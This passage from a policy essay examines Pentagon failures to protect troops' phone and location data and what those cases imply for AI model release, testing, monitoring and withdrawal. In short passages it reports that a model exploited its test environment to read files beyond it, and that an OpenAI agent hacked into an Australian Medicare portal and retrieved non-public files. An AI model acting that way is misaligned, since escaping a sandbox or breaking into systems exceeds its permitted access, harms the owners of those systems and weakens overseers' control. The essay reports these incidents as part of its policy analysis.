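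Pentagon officials made a different legal argument to GAO, saying they believed the department had limited authority over what personnel and contractors did outside an operational area. That may be true of a contractor's phone at home, but it certainly isn't true of a government-issued phone. It is also harder to accept for soldiers' personal devices, because the 2018 order had already required the heads of the department's components to consider the risks of those devices, on and off duty, wherever their people were.

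### A problem that belonged to nobody

The audits suggest a better explanation for the delay in protecting government devices, which is that no official thought the job was theirs.

From May 2024 to October 2025, GAO reviewed five offices under the Secretary of Defense and ten of the department's services, commands and agencies. Its auditors read policies, training materials and security assessments, and interviewed officials. One official, whose office was responsible for ensuring missions could go ahead, did not understand how digital traces could cause a mission to fail. That official sent the auditors to the chief information officer's staff, where another sent them to the intelligence and security office. A senior committee that was supposed to coordinate security across the department met every quarter but had never discussed the subject.

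Officials said the threat didn't fit the priorities the Secretary of Defense set in January 2025, such as reviving the "warrior ethos". GAO pointed out that they had not taken the necessary action before then either.

The department had left individual units to manage the risk. An officer preparing a ship for departure, for example, can brief the crew but can't change a setting on every phone in the Navy. Even a larger organisation could have little control. According to the 2023 advisory on apps, components that used the shared phone service could only ask their staff to remove a risky personal app. One official complained that they couldn't readily see what people had downloaded, though the agency that ran the service said it supplied reports on request. When the advisory came out, the department had not yet agreed on how to carry out 14 of the advisory's 16 recommendations.

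A similar dispute held up the protection of data held by phone companies. The military had more than 568,000 wireless lines in January 2026, under a contract worth up to $2.67 billion (Latchem and Neal, *Hegseth Accused of Exposing Troops to Enemy Spies*, 2026). An inspector general's audit that October found that the Pentagon had never checked whether the companies were protecting data that could show where troops were and whom they contacted. Raw Story's *Hegseth leaves troops exposed to spies as Pentagon ignores phone security warnings* (2026) reports that all three of the audit's recommendations were unresolved, because officials either disagreed about who was responsible or failed to explain how they would fix the problem. In its written reply, the department said the under secretary for intelligence and security should take charge. The auditors found no evidence that foreign intelligence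 services had compromised the military accounts.

The FBI's experience shows that concern among leaders isn't enough to ensure protection. Some people in the bureau called commercial and technical surveillance an "existential" threat. In December 2022, the Justice Department's inspector general found the bureau's efforts disjointed and issued an early warning during its audit. Within weeks, the FBI director made the threat a top-tier risk and ordered a review, and senior officials from 22 divisions joined the review team.

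A year later the auditors asked to see the team's analysis of the FBI's weaknesses and received a single page, which included questions such as whether existing policies were sufficient. The counterintelligence division had already produced a far more detailed study of how surveillance could expose a typical case. The office running the review didn't know about the study until the auditors mentioned it, and the team then appeared to leave out most of the study's findings. The FBI said the page was only an outline and that it was preparing a document to show how the page and the study matched up. The resulting plan was still a draft when the auditors wrote their report. A separate unit had expertise in avoiding surveillance but couldn't require anyone to follow its advice.

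Audits by three separate offices, covering different agencies, repeatedly found missing plans and unclear responsibilities. Auditors are trained to look for these problems, so they were likely to find them, and GAO warns that its ten organisations were not a representative sample. Unclear responsibility would also explain why the Air Force went without a fix for its Windows and Android devices until July 2026, even though the fix took five days.

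### Services and countries that acted earlier

GAO found that only the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had done all four kinds of security assessment that the Defense Department required. The Army, the Air Force and a counterintelligence agency had assessed only operational security. Three other organisations could not show that they had done any of the assessments. The Navy and Space Force had done none, which they blamed on a lack of resources.

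Doing the assessments did not clearly lead to faster protection. The Army disabled advertising IDs on its Windows computers before 2021. Special Operations Command had a complete set of assessments, but as of July 2026 it had done the same only "recently." The command may have been ahead on other measures, but this example is a reason to doubt that more assessments alone would have closed the gap.

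The limited evidence from other countries doesn't show that an earlier warning or a change of procedure was enough. China's military newspaper warned soldiers about smart watches in 2015, and Chinese forces have rarely appeared in the Strava cases. The warning may have worked, or Chinese soldiers may have been using Chinese apps that Western journalists weren't searching. Israel's army changed its procedures after an account with invented runs appeared in 2019, but reporters could still identify thousands of its soldiers in 2024.

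### Whether a stricter ban would have worked

The 2018 order banned location features on deployment but let soldiers keep their phones. Ari Ben Am, an analyst at a Washington think tank, proposes much stricter rules in The Cipher Brief's *Open-Source Intel Makes U.S. Troops an Easier Target for Iran* (2026). He suggests removing advertising IDs from both personal and government phones in sensitive areas, banning unofficial pictures of military facilities, and giving troops alternative phones for personal use, with GPS disabled and no camera. These phones would prevent many leaks but not tracking through roaming networks, so he also wants Congress to push for a replacement for SS7.

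A phone ban protects people much better than it hides places. Suppose 1,000 people live at a base and 95 per cent of them obey an order to hand in their phones. An enemy can no longer use advertising data to track 950 of them, but the other 50 phones still show that the base is occupied and roughly when people there wake up and go to work.

A phone ban can even reveal that a unit is about to leave. If the unit hands in its phones the day before, several hundred devices will disappear from the same town at once. Anyone who has watched the unit before could infer a departure, as reporters did when they noticed three French sailors stop running on the same day.

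Contractors and families are harder to control than troops. The Pentagon could write phone rules into its contracts, but it can't give orders to service members' families. GAO devised a hypothetical attack on an aircraft carrier using information from press releases, ship-tracking sites and online support groups where relatives shared photographs and messages from sailors. Pentagon officials thought the scenario was realistic and said they had seen people target the families of troops during deployments.

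A ban also wouldn't recover information that others already hold. In April 2026, an Iranian hacking group called Handala sent threatening WhatsApp messages to American troops and published what it said were the personal details of 2,300 service members in the Gulf, according to The Cipher Brief. It isn't clear where the details came from, but someone who already has a soldier's name and address can use them whether or not his phone is on.

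The military has reasonable arguments for accepting some risk. The agency that ran the shared phone service told DoD OIG that personal apps helped staff who were travelling or training, and supported their welfare. Two components wanted messaging apps because international texts and calls were expensive. Ethics rules also allow deployed personnel to use official phones for morale with their commander's approval. An official in the Pentagon's intelligence and security office told GAO that training would probably do more good than new policies. A very strict ban might also lead soldiers to hide their phones, which would make them unlikely to ask for help with the settings.

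A commander also knows that taking away phones will immediately make thousands of people unhappy, but can't be sure it will make anyone safer. The public evidence doesn't prove that commercial location data changed where any Iranian missile landed. At a large base that Iran has known about for decades, a commander could reasonably let people keep their phones but require them to turn off whatever features they can.

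The same argument is much weaker at a secret outpost or a hotel that has just started housing troops. A single phone there may reveal something the enemy doesn't know, and the group is small enough for a commander to check that everyone has complied.

Accepting some risk from personal phones doesn't justify leaving advertising IDs on government phones or letting trackers bypass the Army's filter. Fixing both problems would have cost little and still let troops call home.

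## What the record implies for releasing general-purpose models

The cases since 2016 suggest an argument about AI models, which have far more uses than a running app. It goes roughly like this:

1. The companies that made these products judged them harmless.
2. The products gave secrets away through uses and in places that the companies could not see.
3. A general-purpose model has more uses than any of these products, and it combines data from different sources whenever a user asks.
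4. A developer's own review before release will therefore miss some exposures.
5. So a release needs outside testing, monitoring of how people use the model, a way to warn those at risk, and a way to withdraw the model.

The argument is mostly sound, but its claims about what the companies thought and could see are too strong. The developer of a model that anyone can download also can't monitor its use or withdraw it.

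### What the companies could have known

As far as outsiders can tell, Strava, Untappd and Google thought their products were harmless. The location brokers are different. Anomaly Six advertised its software by following phones from the headquarters of the CIA and the NSA, so its salesmen knew what it could do, and an outside tester would have told them nothing new. Only a law, or customers who refused to buy, could have made much difference.

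Strava could have seen the problem before publishing its map. A student found American bases by zooming in on Syria, and anyone at the company could have done the same. Strava's engineers apparently didn't look. That is easier to fix than being unable to see the problem, because a company can tell its reviewers to check for it.

Other exposures were impossible to spot at the time. Google could not have checked its three-dimensional view of Taipei for secret sites without a list of them. The hotel in Manama where a Navy contractor ran laps in 2026 became sensitive only when the war drove Americans out of their base, so even a thorough review of Strava in 2025 would not have picked it out.

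### An ability instead of a map

The most important objection to comparing Strava with a developer that releases a model is that Strava published data, whereas the developer supplies an ability. Anyone could see the bases on Strava's heatmap, but a model's user has to find most of the data about a soldier or have the model search for it.

Everyone saw the same heatmap, so one student could find the problem and make it public. A model is also harder to deal with because it answers each user separately, and an officer it helped to identify would probably never know. The company running the model might notice, though. Anthropic could read the requests of the Iran-linked user who was compiling targeting handbooks, and ban the account.

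Developers can try only a tiny fraction of a model's uses before release. Suppose 100 testers each try 50 tasks a day for 30 days, for a total of 150,000 tasks. If 100 million people then each make one request a day, they will pass that number in about two minutes. A harmful use that comes up once in a million requests would come up about 100 times on the first day. If the testers chose tasks the way users do, they would have an 86 per cent chance of missing it. Real testers do better because they look for harmful uses deliberately, but they mainly find the kinds they have already thought of.

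A review will therefore almost certainly miss some exposures, but that doesn't mean they will be serious. The public record contains no proven case of commercial location data changing where a missile landed. That is a reason to prefer less burdensome precautions, such as a few weeks of outside testing, to more burdensome ones, such as holding back every model for a year.

### The same review for a heatmap and a model

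The table applies seven questions to the 2017 heatmap and to a model that can work out where a photograph was taken. Privacy reviewers usually ask about names and consent, and AI developers ask about weapons, hacking and harmful requests. The last three questions come from the cases since 2016.

| Question | Heatmap in 2017 | Model that locates photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name anyone? | No | Not necessarily |
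| Can the people affected opt out? | Yes, if they change a setting | The person who uploads a picture chooses to; others in it may not know |
| Does it help people build weapons or hack computers? | No | Not directly |
| Does it refuse openly harmful requests? | Not applicable | It may, but most requests to locate a picture look innocent |
| What does it reveal where few other people use it? | Bases in war zones | Perhaps little, because few pictures of such places are online |
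| What could someone learn by adding another source? | Names, from Strava's leaderboards | Which base, from a list of known bases |
| Whom could it harm besides its users? | Everyone else at the base | Anyone in someone else's picture |

The Strava heatmap would have passed a review that asked only the usual questions. A reviewer who also asked what it showed in places with few users would have found the problem in an afternoon by looking at the map of Syria, without any secret information.

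The same question could be falsely reassuring about the photograph model, because if the model did badly on photographs of remote deserts, a reviewer might conclude that soldiers there were safe. Asking about adding another source corrects this, since an enemy may already have a list of bases to compare the photographs with.

A fair test would therefore give the model a list as well. With 40 possible bases, guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. A model that was right 30 per cent of the time could still help identify a base, because soldiers post more than one picture. On average, it would name the right base for three out of ten pictures taken there. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other 39 bases, the chance that any one of those came up three times would be less than 3 per cent. Real mistakes would cluster on bases that look alike, so the answers would be less reliable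 than this, but scoring each picture separately would still underestimate the danger.

A developer that found the problem would still have to decide what to do about it. Strava could have hidden little-used places from the start, instead of waiting until March 2018, and few cyclists would have missed them. But reporters also work out where photographs were taken, to check whether pictures of missile strikes are genuine. If a developer made its model refuse pictures that show uniforms or military vehicles, it would hinder those reporters more than a spy agency with its own software.

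### What the labs forbid and what they test

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have rules against monitoring people without their consent. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits this in one line. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit unauthorised attempts to aggregate or monitor people's private or sensitive information, as well as facial recognition databases built without consent.

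Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed. It prohibits tracking people's locations or movements without their consent, even by analysing data already collected. It also prohibits identifying or locating the people behind anonymous accounts in order to harass, surveil or harm them. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies similar rules to agents that track people's movements or online activity.

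These privacy rules protect individuals, so they have the same gap as Strava's defence of its heatmap. Anthropic's policy allows "aggregated or anonymized analysis" unless it serves a prohibited purpose, and the heatmap was both aggregated and anonymised. OpenAI's rule covers "private or sensitive information", which may not include names printed under published photographs. Both companies also prohibit weapons work, and Anthropic mentions targeting, so the Iranian handbooks would have broken the rules anyway. But a student who asked a model to look for unusual activity in a desert would probably break none of them, and a spy could send the same request.

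Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the policy in force since 12 November draws on misuse the company had seen over the past year, including surveillance. This supports the case for monitoring models after release, since the company learned from that misuse what its earlier rules had left unclear.

A company's rule against tracking people doesn't show whether it tests its models for that use. Anthropic does to some extent. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated a "tracking and surveillance suite", part of a set of tests that use conversations of several messages. These tests check how a model responds to prompts related to the company's policies, not how well it could find somebody if the request looked innocent. Anthropic has also measured that kind of ability in its evaluations of military intelligence tasks. The policies of OpenAI and Google describe no such tests, but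 one wouldn't expect a list of prohibited uses to include them.

The release review in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has separate sections on child safety, self-harm, political bias, elections and influence campaigns, but none on tracking or identifying people. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files beyond that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

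AI companies' strictest controls target dangers other than the exposure of military and intelligence operations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes special safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which the company relaxes for organisations it has vetted. OpenAI likewise planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updates thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and a model that helped someone find an officer's home would not cross either.

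A threshold for a model's ability to find people would help only if the company decided in advance what score would trigger it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's decisions about thresholds ultimately rest on "vibes", though he thinks most of them are good. He asks what result would have changed the company's mind about biological risk. Because outsiders don't know the limit, they can't check whether a new model has passed it.

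A developer's own review can still catch the risk that a model will identify people. In 2023 OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 that could analyse faces, but it withheld face recognition from the public. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reports that one concern was the law in places that require consent for using biometric data. If so, the law gave OpenAI's reviewers a reason to look for that risk. A photograph of a street or a barracks contains no biometric data, so those laws give reviewers no similar reason to check whether a model can work out where it was taken.

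### Warning the people at risk

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they could warn a government privately about a danger they had found. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had promptly told the US government, consulted officials about what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

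Warning the public went less smoothly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. On Wednesday, the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, while a separate government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. The joint statement later explained that the weaknesses reported to the government were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on the newer encryption.

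The labs could give a private warning because they knew what they had found. They were looking for weaknesses in cryptography and could work out which systems relied on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two other attacks in July, neither of which affected any system in use. For the more serious weaknesses, the labs also had an obvious government to tell and a replacement to recommend.

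An exposure that nobody has recognised offers none of these advantages. Even if Strava could have contacted the Pentagon directly in November 2017, it would have had nothing to report, because nobody had recognised the exposure yet. Even after someone recognises an exposure, there may be no good replacement for what it revealed. For example, an officer can't change his face the way a bank can change its encryption.

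A breach in Australia shows that a warning can be slow to arrive even when the developer knows about the problem. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public files, which Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) also reports.

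OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

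This was a hack rather than an inadvertent exposure, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. But it is a useful warning about when to hold reviews, because the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A review held just before a public release could have come too late.

The Medicare delay can be compared with two earlier ones.

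| Case | Until someone noticed | Until those responsible knew | Until they acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strava heatmap | 87 days after publication | Almost at once, through public posts | 188 days to the Pentagon's order |
| Advertising data and special forces | Unknown | 2016, in a private briefing | Up to 10 years to disable advertising IDs |
| Medicare breach | Up to 54 days | At least 29 more days | 4 days to begin strengthening the system |

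A better reporting channel shortens only the time between noticing a problem and telling the people responsible. It could have saved Australia about a month, but it would have made almost no difference in the heatmap case, where Ruser announced the problem on Twitter, or in the advertising data case, where the contractor briefed special forces directly.

To notice problems sooner, developers also need a way for people such as students, soldiers and foreign officials to tell them what a model has revealed. They need someone ready to respond to these reports even at weekends, as Ukraine's complaint about Google's maps suggests.

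A private channel has drawbacks as well. Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exactly when they found the cryptographic weaknesses, which may protect the findings but also stops outsiders from judging how long anyone waited. A channel to the US government also doesn't guarantee a timely warning to anyone else, and the next sailor or officer whom a model exposes may well be French or Australian.

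### Withdrawing a model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. A company may also be able to withhold one ability and leave the rest, as OpenAI did with face recognition.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies, and the developer can't see what people ask them. Strava couldn't recall copies of its old heatmap either, but those went out of date as soldiers moved. A downloaded model can be applied to new data for years.

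Testing before release therefore matters much more for these models. A developer could also run the model as an online service for a few months, watch how people use it, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. This would reveal some exposures that testers had missed, but not those that depend on a future war. It would also do nothing about the capable models that people have already downloaded.

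Publishing weights also helps people keep secrets. An official can edit a sensitive document with a model on his department's computers without sending the document to OpenAI or Anthropic. The same is true of a journalist investigating an intelligence agency. If every developer kept its weights private, they would have to trust an outside company with their secrets or do without the best tools.

### Regulating the data instead

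Limits on access to data would work even against a model that nobody monitors, because a model can't find a soldier's phone in a location file that its user can't get. They would also hinder human analysts, who worked without general-purpose models in almost all the earlier cases. For phone locations, a well-enforced ban on sales would probably protect soldiers more than any condition on releasing models, though current American limits still allow some resale.

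But a ban on sales can't protect information that nobody sells. Soldiers post their own runs, and the Iran-linked user took names from the captions of published military photographs. The armed forces could easily print fewer names, but they can't remove every copy of the old captions. A developer can still offer some protection for this kind of data by refusing requests and monitoring use, at least against users who depend on its service.

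### Exceptions for journalists and governments

Strict limits on identifying people and places would also prevent exposures that serve the public. Reporters used such methods to identify a Russian officer living under a false name in Naples and to show that an American missile had probably hit a school in Iran. Google allows exceptions to its rules where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, and Anthropic exempts journalism as long as it doesn't serve a prohibited purpose.

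A model can't easily check whether a user is a journalist. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5, another recent model, to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. The company could vet journalists in advance, as it vets cybersecurity and biology researchers. That would suit large newspapers better than unknown investigators, and a student like Ruser might not have qualified.

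Governments are likely to keep these abilities even if the public loses access. Anthropic's policy allows contracts that adapt its restrictions to the mission and legal powers of certain government customers. OpenAI permits national security and intelligence work that it has reviewed and approved, but excludes uses such as mass domestic surveillance.

Governments are well placed to help with testing. A counter-intelligence service already knows where its secret sites are and who its officers are, so it can check a model's answers better than any outside researcher. It could run the test on its own computers and give the developer only the score, without revealing any secrets.

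The service would also learn from the same test how well the model might work against other countries' officers. If the score was high, the service would have a reason to keep quiet and use the model itself, as American agencies may have done with advertising data after 2016. Governments could reduce this risk by also sending the scores to a body that does not collect intelligence, such as GAO, whose auditors have already examined the Pentagon's failures to protect its own people.
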